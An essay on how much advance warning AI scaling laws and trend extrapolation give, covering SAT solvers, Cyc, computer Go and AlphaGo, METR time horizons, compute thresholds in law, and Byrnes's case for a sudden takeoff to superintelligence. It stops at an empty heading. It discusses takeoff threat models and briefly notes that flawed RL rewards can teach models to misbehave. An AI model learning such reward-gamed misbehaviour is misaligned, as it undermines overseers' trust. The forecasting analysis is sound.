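Twenty years of hardware improvements let the old solvers solve 27 more problems, while solvers with better algorithms solved 41 more on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Together, the two improvements added 138 problems, about twice the sum of their separate effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the progress between hardware and algorithms.

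The individual solvers varied even more. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Someone who tested only Grasp would have concluded that faster hardware barely helped.

Much of the algorithmic progress came from a change of method in the late 1990s. When earlier solvers reached a contradiction, they backed up and tried another value. Newer ones also work out which choices caused the contradiction and add a rule that stops them from repeating that combination elsewhere in the search. Measuring the older solvers' speed would not have shown how much this would help. The experiment covers only two generations of hardware and one set of problems, which the researchers chose partly because old solvers could handle some of them, so it can't establish a law for forecasting.

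### Expert systems had no equivalent of a rating

An expert system applies rules that people have entered to reach conclusions in some field, such as medicine. The obvious measure of its scale is the number of rules. The largest attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Lenat (1995) describes it as an expert system for all everyday objects and actions. Its rules include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

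In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. According to an article by David Auerbach, excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years, and Lenat said it would need 100 million to reason as a human does. Rules and assertions are different units, but the target had grown by a factor of hundreds.

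Liu writes in *Cyc* that the project eventually reached 30 million rules and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence, and partly blames the company's secrecy for the lack of evidence.

Nobody seems to have published a curve relating the number of rules in Cyc to its ability. Plotting one would have required running the same test on Cyc at 1 million rules, again at 5 million, and so on. Chess programs had ratings, so programmers could see how much each increase in speed improved their play. Without a comparable measure, neither Lenat nor his critics could tell how close Cyc was to common sense, or whether it was getting closer at all.

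Progress may have been slower than expected partly because rules need exceptions. "Cats have four legs" needs one for injured cats and another for the rare cat born with extra legs. If each new rule brings more exceptions, the work grows faster than the number of topics covered. Progress could still have followed a measurable law with poor returns, but outsiders didn't have the project data they needed to find it.

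### Go before AlphaGo

The methods used in chess programs worked badly in Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so a program that examines every move can't look nearly as many moves ahead. Rules for judging a Go position are also hard to write. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

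Progress sped up in 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many partly random games from a position to the end, counts how often each side wins, and spends more of its time on the moves that do well, rather than scoring the position with hand-written rules. How much a program gained from more computing power depended on its method. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, notes that extra processors became useful again after the switch to Monte Carlo tree search, because a program can play many of these games in parallel.

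Strong amateur Go players have dan ranks, with higher numbers for better players. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the program Zen reached 1 dan on KGS, an online Go server, in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Zen also reached 6 dan in 2012.

The other record comes from handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. By 2011, programs had beaten professionals with seven stones and then with six. In March 2012, Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with five stones and then with four. Progress on this measure then nearly stopped. Two years later, the program Crazy Stone also needed four stones to beat the professional Norimoto Yoda, The Escapist reported.

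AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, as warning that data from before programs played on KGS are poor because few programs entered human tournaments. Thompson and colleagues still fitted a line to 104 results since 1990. The line rises by 246 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same slope as in chess, but the typical error was about 400 Elo, compared with 180 in chess. At these slopes, that is equivalent to misjudging the computing power by a factor of 40 in Go and 5.6 in chess.

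In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best human players in four years. He was off by one year. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1.

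I give this forecast only partial credit. Yamashita fitted his line when Monte Carlo programs were improving fastest, and their progress then slowed. If he had refitted it in early 2015, just before AlphaGo arrived, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate.

Other people's expectations varied widely. In a 2011 discussion, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one Go player guessed that better-than-human play was perhaps ten years away. In a 2014 article, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also expected it to take about another decade. But in early 2015, the games researcher Michael Bowling told Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that it would take at most five years. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so it's misleading to say that the field as a whole expected another decade.

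### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks AlphaGo clearly broke the trend. When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, he said it was at least a decade ahead of the previous rate of progress. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his later argument that nearly all of AlphaGo's components already existed, yet it performed far better than earlier programs would have suggested. A new system can share 19 of its 20 key ideas with its predecessor and still be much more than 5% better, so gradual progress in the ideas doesn't mean ability will rise gradually too.

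Brundage replied that the old trend came from small teams with little data and hardware. Google was willing to spend far more, so a fair forecast would have adjusted for the extra effort. With that adjustment, AlphaGo might have been a few years early or not early at all. DeepMind's tests supported part of this argument. AlphaGo's rating rose as the company gave it more processors, although each doubling added only a roughly constant or shrinking number of points.

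AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo. At the average rate of 84 Elo a year that Thompson and colleagues give for Go, that is nearly 13 years of progress. If hardware alone explained the lead, AlphaGo would have needed about 24,000 times as much computing power as its rivals, at 246 Elo per tenfold increase. These estimates are rough because a win rate so close to 100% gives only an imprecise estimate of the lead, and the opponents included weak programs. The averages also include AlphaGo's own generation and mix programs that used very different methods.

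The new method must also have contributed a lot. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined both with Monte Carlo tree search. It learned from human games and then from self-play. Without the search, its networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which relied on thousands of simulated games.

I think Yudkowsky is right about the chart, and Brundage is right that it left out something important. But adjusting for Google's spending would have required knowing about it. According to computer-go.info, large companies began putting money into computer Go in early 2016, and probably earlier in private. DeepMind may have seen its own versions improve step by step over many months, though Issawiki treats this as an open question. If so, that gradual progress would have looked like a sudden jump to everyone outside the company.

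### Where the successor was visible

The best public sign that a program like AlphaGo was coming came from a much weaker program than the leading ones. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported training a neural network on professional games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network beat GNU Go, a traditional search program, in 86% of games without looking ahead. MIT Technology Review covered the result that month under a headline that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months later.

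The network would not have changed a chart of the best program's rating, because Zen and Crazy Stone were stronger. Its result was informative because it reached that level without search, which researchers already knew how to add. A forecaster had to consider how well the new method played with so few resources and ask how much better it would play with more computing power. AlphaZero's scaling laws later made it possible to answer such questions in small games, but nobody had measured anything like them in 2014.

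Chess went through the same change soon afterwards. In 2015, Matthew Lai's Giraffe, a chess program that relied on deep learning, had a rating of 2,412, about the level of hand-written programs from the late 1990s. Two years later, AlphaZero beat Stockfish. AlphaZero never played in the Swedish tests, so AI Impacts' record, which runs until 2018, shows no jump at that point. Anyone following only that record would have seen the old trend continue.

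## How much warning time does a known regularity give, and to whom?

A scaling law that holds over the next hundredfold increase in compute gives about one to three years of warning. The exact amount depends mainly on how fast developers improve their algorithms, which the law doesn't predict. The developer gets most of that warning, because it has the small training runs and decides whether to share the forecast.

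### From extrapolation range to years

Suppose a developer has fitted a law to runs as large as today's largest, and the law stays accurate for runs up to k times larger. If the compute in the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches g^T times today's level after T years. The law runs out when g^T = k, so the warning time is

T = ln(k) / ln(g)

Most published estimates of the growth in training compute are between four- and fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, extrapolating over a 100-fold range of compute gives ln(100)/ln(4.5), or about 3.1 years, of warning.

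Better algorithms shorten the warning time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that gain multiplies the growth in compute, g becomes 27 and the warning time falls to 1.4 years. With the threefold gain used earlier, it would be 1.8 years. The table applies the formula to ranges over which researchers have tested their forecasts.

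| Law | Range | Warning at 4.5-fold growth | Warning if algorithms add sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates in RL on maths problems | 2 | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Elo ratings in StarPilot and Craftax | 10 | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| Hypothetical law | 100 | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Delphi's pretraining loss | 300 | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| GPT-4's pretraining loss | 10,000 | 6.1 years | 2.8 years |

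The figures for RL probably overstate the warning time. RL training compute grew at least tenfold a year between o1 and o3. At that pace, a twofold range of compute lasts under four months, even without better algorithms.

The figures for pretraining are generous too, because developers fit their laws to runs far smaller than their largest ones. Delphi's forecast reached 10^23 FLOP, which is less than DeepMind spent on Gopher in 2021, so it gave no warning about frontier models at all. If the largest run in the fit used a fraction s of the compute in today's largest run, part of the range goes on catching up, and the formula becomes

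T = ln(k·s) / ln(g)

If a scaling law can be extrapolated over a 300-fold increase in compute, and the small runs use a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs, the law can predict results only up to three times frontier compute. That gives nine months of warning, or four months if algorithms also improve.

OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 extended to compute well beyond the frontier. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes 2.8 years, close to the actual gap between the releases. In principle, OpenAI could have made its forecast near the start of that period, but it waited until training had begun, so the usable warning lasted only for the rest of the training run and the testing that followed.

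### What better algorithms do to the forecast

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods don't. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. Someone who tested the design only in small runs would see little saving and would expect the large model to need almost four times as much compute as it does.

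Davidson thinks that AI companies probably remeasure their efficiency every few months, which would keep this error small in their own figures. Outsiders with small budgets can't do the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained each combination with at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is a factor of 44 in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This may be lower than the sixfold estimate partly because the runs were smaller, but the two estimates also use different benchmarks, and public recipes leave out whatever companies keep secret.

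Algorithms also seem to have become more important relative to compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms, but Kaplan now says that algorithms have dominated in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Compute would still matter, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need a lot of it.

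The simplest version of the formula counts only FLOP, so it fails when efficiency also improves. If the largest run stops growing, g is 1, ln(g) is 0, and the formula gives an infinite warning time. But if efficiency still improves sixfold a year, a range of 100 lasts only 2.6 years. A scaling law describes one recipe, so the forecaster has to get the sixfold figure from somewhere else, usually by extending a past trend.

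### Turning loss into dates

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, was an ambitious attempt to get from a scaling law to a date. It estimates when AI could automate scientific research, by asking when a language model could write a scientific paper that a reader can't tell from a human one. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Hoffmann's formula gives the model's loss for a given amount of compute, and therefore how far the loss is above its floor.
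2. This gap determines how much text an ideal judge would need to read to be 90% sure whether a human or the model wrote it.
3. People are worse judges than that, so Epoch AI multiplies the amount of text by a slowdown factor. The model passes when a person would need to read more than the length of a typical paper.
4. Projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency turn the required compute into a date.

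We can approximate the second step by dividing the evidence a judge needs by the average evidence per token. A judge who starts with even odds needs odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% sure, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. On average, each token supplies as many nats as the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. For Chinchilla this gap was 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would need about nine tokens.

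Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens and people need ten times as much text as an ideal judge to recognize the model's writing. The model then has to fool the ideal judge for 1,000 tokens, so the gap must shrink to 0.0022 nats. That takes about 10^37 FLOP by Hoffmann's constants. If people need 100 times as much text, it takes about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. Nobody has measured this factor, and a tenfold change in it changes the required compute by a factor of three million. Compute would take ten years to grow that much at 4.5-fold a year, or four and a half years at 27-fold a year.

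Epoch AI gave ranges for the uncertain quantities and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. It defined transformative AI as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Correcting the errors in Hoffmann's constants moves the dates earlier.

The weakest assumption is that a model is as competent as a human if nobody can tell their work apart. This is plausible for a perfect judge, who would eventually catch every false result. But the method also allows for imperfect judges, who might accept a well-written paper about an experiment that would never work. The worse the judge, the sooner the model counts as a scientist.

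The approach can also overestimate the compute needed, because an AI system could transform research without ever writing like a person. Epoch AI therefore treats its estimate as an upper bound. This makes the estimate less useful as a warning, because it gives the latest date by which people should be ready, not the earliest.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a less formal forecast of the same kind in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining losses, measured on a sample of its own code. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he says he expects new transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

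How soon that happens depends on which part of the curve one extends. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732.

| Rate of decline | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
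|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The newer rate is based on models spanning less than a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample is small and that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts there is one. Even if the dates are right, people would know when to expect something but not what to prepare for. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

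### Extending a trend instead

A trend over calendar time, such as the growth in METR's time horizons, already gives dates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

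Earlier extrapolations of this trend have been both too low and too high. Extending METR's original doubling time of seven months from one hour in March 2025 would have given about seven hours by November 2026. Some people who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL would bring eight-hour horizons by August of that year. Progress did speed up, to a doubling about every 135 days, but there was no very large jump.

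In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of at least 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original forecast. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the agreement may be partly luck.

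Another forecast has not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 post on the tenfold yearly rate, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so much faster than the total. Ten months later, METR's doubling time is about the same.

These misses happened because the slope changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best described three measures of progress. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump, which nobody could have predicted from the older line, and rose two to three times as fast.

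The level of the trend is less certain than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those estimates could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Cotra's uncertainty in early 2026 was larger, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 13 months at the same pace.

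Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who watched models make the first increase would have expected the second to happen just as quickly.

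Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months if both improved at the same rate. The lag could be longer, because Naam finds that performance on real work at OpenAI improved much more slowly than the benchmark between June and October 2026. METR's own new tests also suggest a gap. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

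When AI does well on a benchmark before it can do the corresponding real work, the benchmark gives early warning of work that AI will eventually do. This is safer than a late warning, but people may stop heeding it before it comes true.

### What a score near zero hides

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

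Nobody could have told from the March scores how close models were to 50%. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of the odds of success rising steadily, a model that goes from 1% to 70.3% in eight months passes 50% after just under seven. At the same pace, a model that starts at 0.1% would take about ten months to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% would take more than thirteen. In March, all three would have appeared as "under 1%", and nobody knew the pace yet.

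Developers can learn more from such a test by running it many more times or by giving hints, as the earlier work on small language models did. They also have to settle the test setup before they forecast, because the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results came from the setup, not the model, and no scaling law for training covers it.

### Who sees the forecast

Unlike outsiders, a developer has the results of its small runs, knows how much compute it plans to use for its next model, and can test internal models before release. Anthropic's curves show how large that last advantage can be. An unreleased model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, as 机器之心 reports. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public in November, scored 179.4, and by then Anthropic had an internal model at 186.3.

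Independent evaluators sometimes get access, but they can't always share what they learn. METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore know the conclusion, that AI may be making progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, but can't weigh most of the evidence for it. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes it more important for readers to see it.

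Anthropic's reason is serious. A detailed scaling law shows competitors which methods work and how well, so publishing it could bring forward the capabilities it predicts. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's published losses give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he published them because he considers shared safety measures more urgent. A curve of past losses reveals less than a detailed scaling law, but it also gives less warning because readers have to extend it themselves without knowing what the company plans to train next.

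Outsiders can't simply combine the two companies' curves, either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. The two companies also measured their losses on different data.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing three things: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. The measurements could reveal an acceleration that has already begun, but they don't include a forecast for the next model, which a regulator would need in order to act before training starts.

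### Rules that act on forecasts or on compute

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not anything it had observed in current ones. An advance warning should work this way, but the same company makes the forecast, judges it and acts on it, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

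Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. A developer knows its compute budget before training begins, so Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. This gives the Commission some notice of a large training run, but not of what the model will be able to do.

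The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and to give their assumptions. They share this with the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish it in full.

Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in about 15 months. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26, which most of this year's Claude models did not reach. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company has recommended since June that the threshold be lowered to 10^25. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient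 than theirs. At the sixfold rate, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of efficiency improvements.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws based on compute thresholds rest on the fragile assumption that larger pretraining runs drive progress. While that holds, regulators can watch a few rich companies, track their chips, and use scaling laws to estimate roughly what each new model will be able to do. Caputo saw signs that pretraining was running out of data and that companies were turning to reasoning models instead. He warned that progress could then come from more companies and by routes the thresholds don't measure, and recommended also tracking data, algorithmic advances and the compute used to answer questions.

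His premise has held up only in part. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so progress there did come mainly from later training, as Mowshowitz observes. Then the loss began to fall fast, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as evidence that pretraining has not stalled. Pretraining still drives progress, but this doesn't justify the thresholds, because compute has become a poor measure of that progress. Anthropic's losses also fell sharply in 2026, in models that mostly stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

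Pachocki would put the limit on loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would automatically account for better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure what RL adds. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports it, with scores from Anthropic's internal index.

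| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit by doing more RL on smaller models, which he considers riskier because flaws in the rewards can teach a model to misbehave. A developer could also make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, which are harder to manipulate but come later.

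## What would an AI paradigm without a known scaling law mean for warning time?

A new AI paradigm without a known scaling law could give years of warning or almost none, depending on why nobody knows the law. If nobody has tried to measure it, a few weeks of small experiments may be enough to find it. If going from useless to superhuman takes only a handful of chips, even a perfectly measured law would give only days or weeks of warning.

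### Four reasons a law might be unknown

A paradigm may have a scaling law that nobody has measured. AlphaZero's agents presumably improved as regularly in 2017 as they did in 2021, when Jones published the first scaling law for them. Measuring such a law takes little compute, since Neumann and Gros saw their first clear trend on a desktop computer. But a few working systems have to exist first, and someone has to think the paradigm is worth measuring.

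A law may also hold only in a metric that nobody uses. In Craftax, for example, someone who recorded only average returns might have concluded that progress was unpredictable. Rescoring old runs takes little work if the developer kept the detailed results, but the forecaster still has to guess the right metric and work out what a given score means in practice.

Small systems may show no sign of an ability until they reach a threshold, as on the flat stretch in Hex. Some thresholds disappear when testers allow more attempts or set easier versions of the task. If the threshold remains, the warning can start only after a system has crossed it. If a dangerous ability takes ten times as much compute as the threshold, and the compute used in the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the warning time is about a year and a half. A developer who increases compute tenfold in a single step gets no warning.

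Finally, a paradigm may have a known scaling law but need so little compute that researchers can cross the whole range in weeks. Training with 10^21 FLOP takes 29 days on one chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the speed of a data-centre chip from 2023. A run with a hundredth of that compute takes seven hours. Under the warning-time formula, a hundredfold range gave 3.1 years of warning because developers had to wait for budgets and data centres to grow. In this case, a researcher could start the dangerous run the day after fitting the law.

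### Byrnes's case for almost no warning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes the most detailed argument that the next paradigm will arrive this way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different paradigm, "brain-like AGI", to reach superintelligence suddenly.

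Byrnes starts from the human brain as an existence proof. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. People have used that one design, barely changed since they lived on the savannah, to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists and that nobody has discovered it yet.

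Few people would dispute that such an algorithm exists, but it is much less certain that it is simple. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on the post that the brain seems far more complex than a language model. He added that even a simple idea can take years to get working. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in 30 pages, yet developing them took many years of research.

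Byrnes next argues that different algorithms have different scaling curves. He cites a 2020 comparison by Kaplan's team, which found different curves for transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) adds that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Byrnes infers that today's curves are irrelevant to the next paradigm.

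This shows that a scaling law for one algorithm can't be applied to another, so the next paradigm's law would have to be measured separately. That might not be hard, since Kaplan's team measured both curves with small models and an observer in 2018 could have done the same.

Byrnes then argues that the new paradigm will need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He bases the guess on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in this post.

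The table shows how long several amounts of training would take, assuming the work divides perfectly among chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The third row uses Greenblatt's rough figure for the computation a human brain does in a lifetime.

| Training compute | One chip | Ten chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes) | 19 months | 2 months | 1.4 hours |
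| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (a human lifetime) | 24 years | 2.4 years | 21 hours |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 1,600 years | 160 years | 2 months |

Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Ten of the chips in the table would do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, a quarter of what his thousandfold figure implies.

Finally, he estimates that getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The upper figure is one year's work for a team of 30. The scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of work between the same two points.

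The estimate depends on how the system learns. Language models quickly become useful by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this imitation also makes it hard for them to go far beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It wouldn't impress anyone until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't, and he thinks any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would have stopped it before it could do that work. Once it reached human level, its developers could make it larger and faster and run many copies.

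Byrnes expects the gap to last between zero and two years in calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points within a week. He doubts that developers would sell the system, or even use it much themselves, before it passed the second point, so sales figures and public benchmarks would give no warning.

Byrnes's scenario therefore combines a threshold with a very small compute requirement. Each reduces warning, and together they reduce it much more, because observers see nothing before the threshold and have little time after it. But part of the reason they see nothing is that a new paradigm gets little attention until it can do something language models can't, and that standard keeps rising. Byrnes compares the new paradigm's likely status to that of probabilistic programming today, which does well on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses, but which most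 people ignore. Someone who carefully tested such a niche method might find a scaling law long before the method impressed anyone.

### What changed in 2026

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes replied in 2025 by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved, even though there had long been a million-dollar prize for doing so.

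That example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs accepted every step.

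The proof doesn't refute Byrnes's reply, since a famous and valuable result did go undiscovered for more than 160 years. It does weaken two related claims he made. He had suggested that the proof might be short and elegant, as many are in hindsight. The first proof found is enormous, although formal proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones and somebody may find a shorter argument. He had also expected language models to remain research tools, like a software library or a search engine. Claude's part in the proof makes it more plausible that language models will help find the next paradigm. In that case the paradigm could arrive sooner, and probably inside a large AI company, where the people with the most compute would see it first.

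Byrnes still expects a sudden takeoff. In his February 2026 post, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models since 2018 have raised training efficiency by probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer itself and the correction to model sizes by Hoffmann's team. He attributes most of the rest of the reported progress to better data, tuning for particular hardware, and ways of counting that overstate the gain.

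For example, Byrnes considers a small model, nanochat, that matches GPT-2 for a six-hundredth of the 2019 training cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. If a new learning algorithm gets close to its best possible efficiency soon after people start using it, the need for a long series of improvements won't slow its progress. Byrnes considers this only weak evidence and admits that he has no experience training language models.

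In early 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" because language models keep improving in many ways, and he acknowledged that he probably would not have predicted how capable they had become. He still thought they would never build up whole new fields of knowledge as people do, and still expected the next paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or faster.

### Would weaker versions come first?

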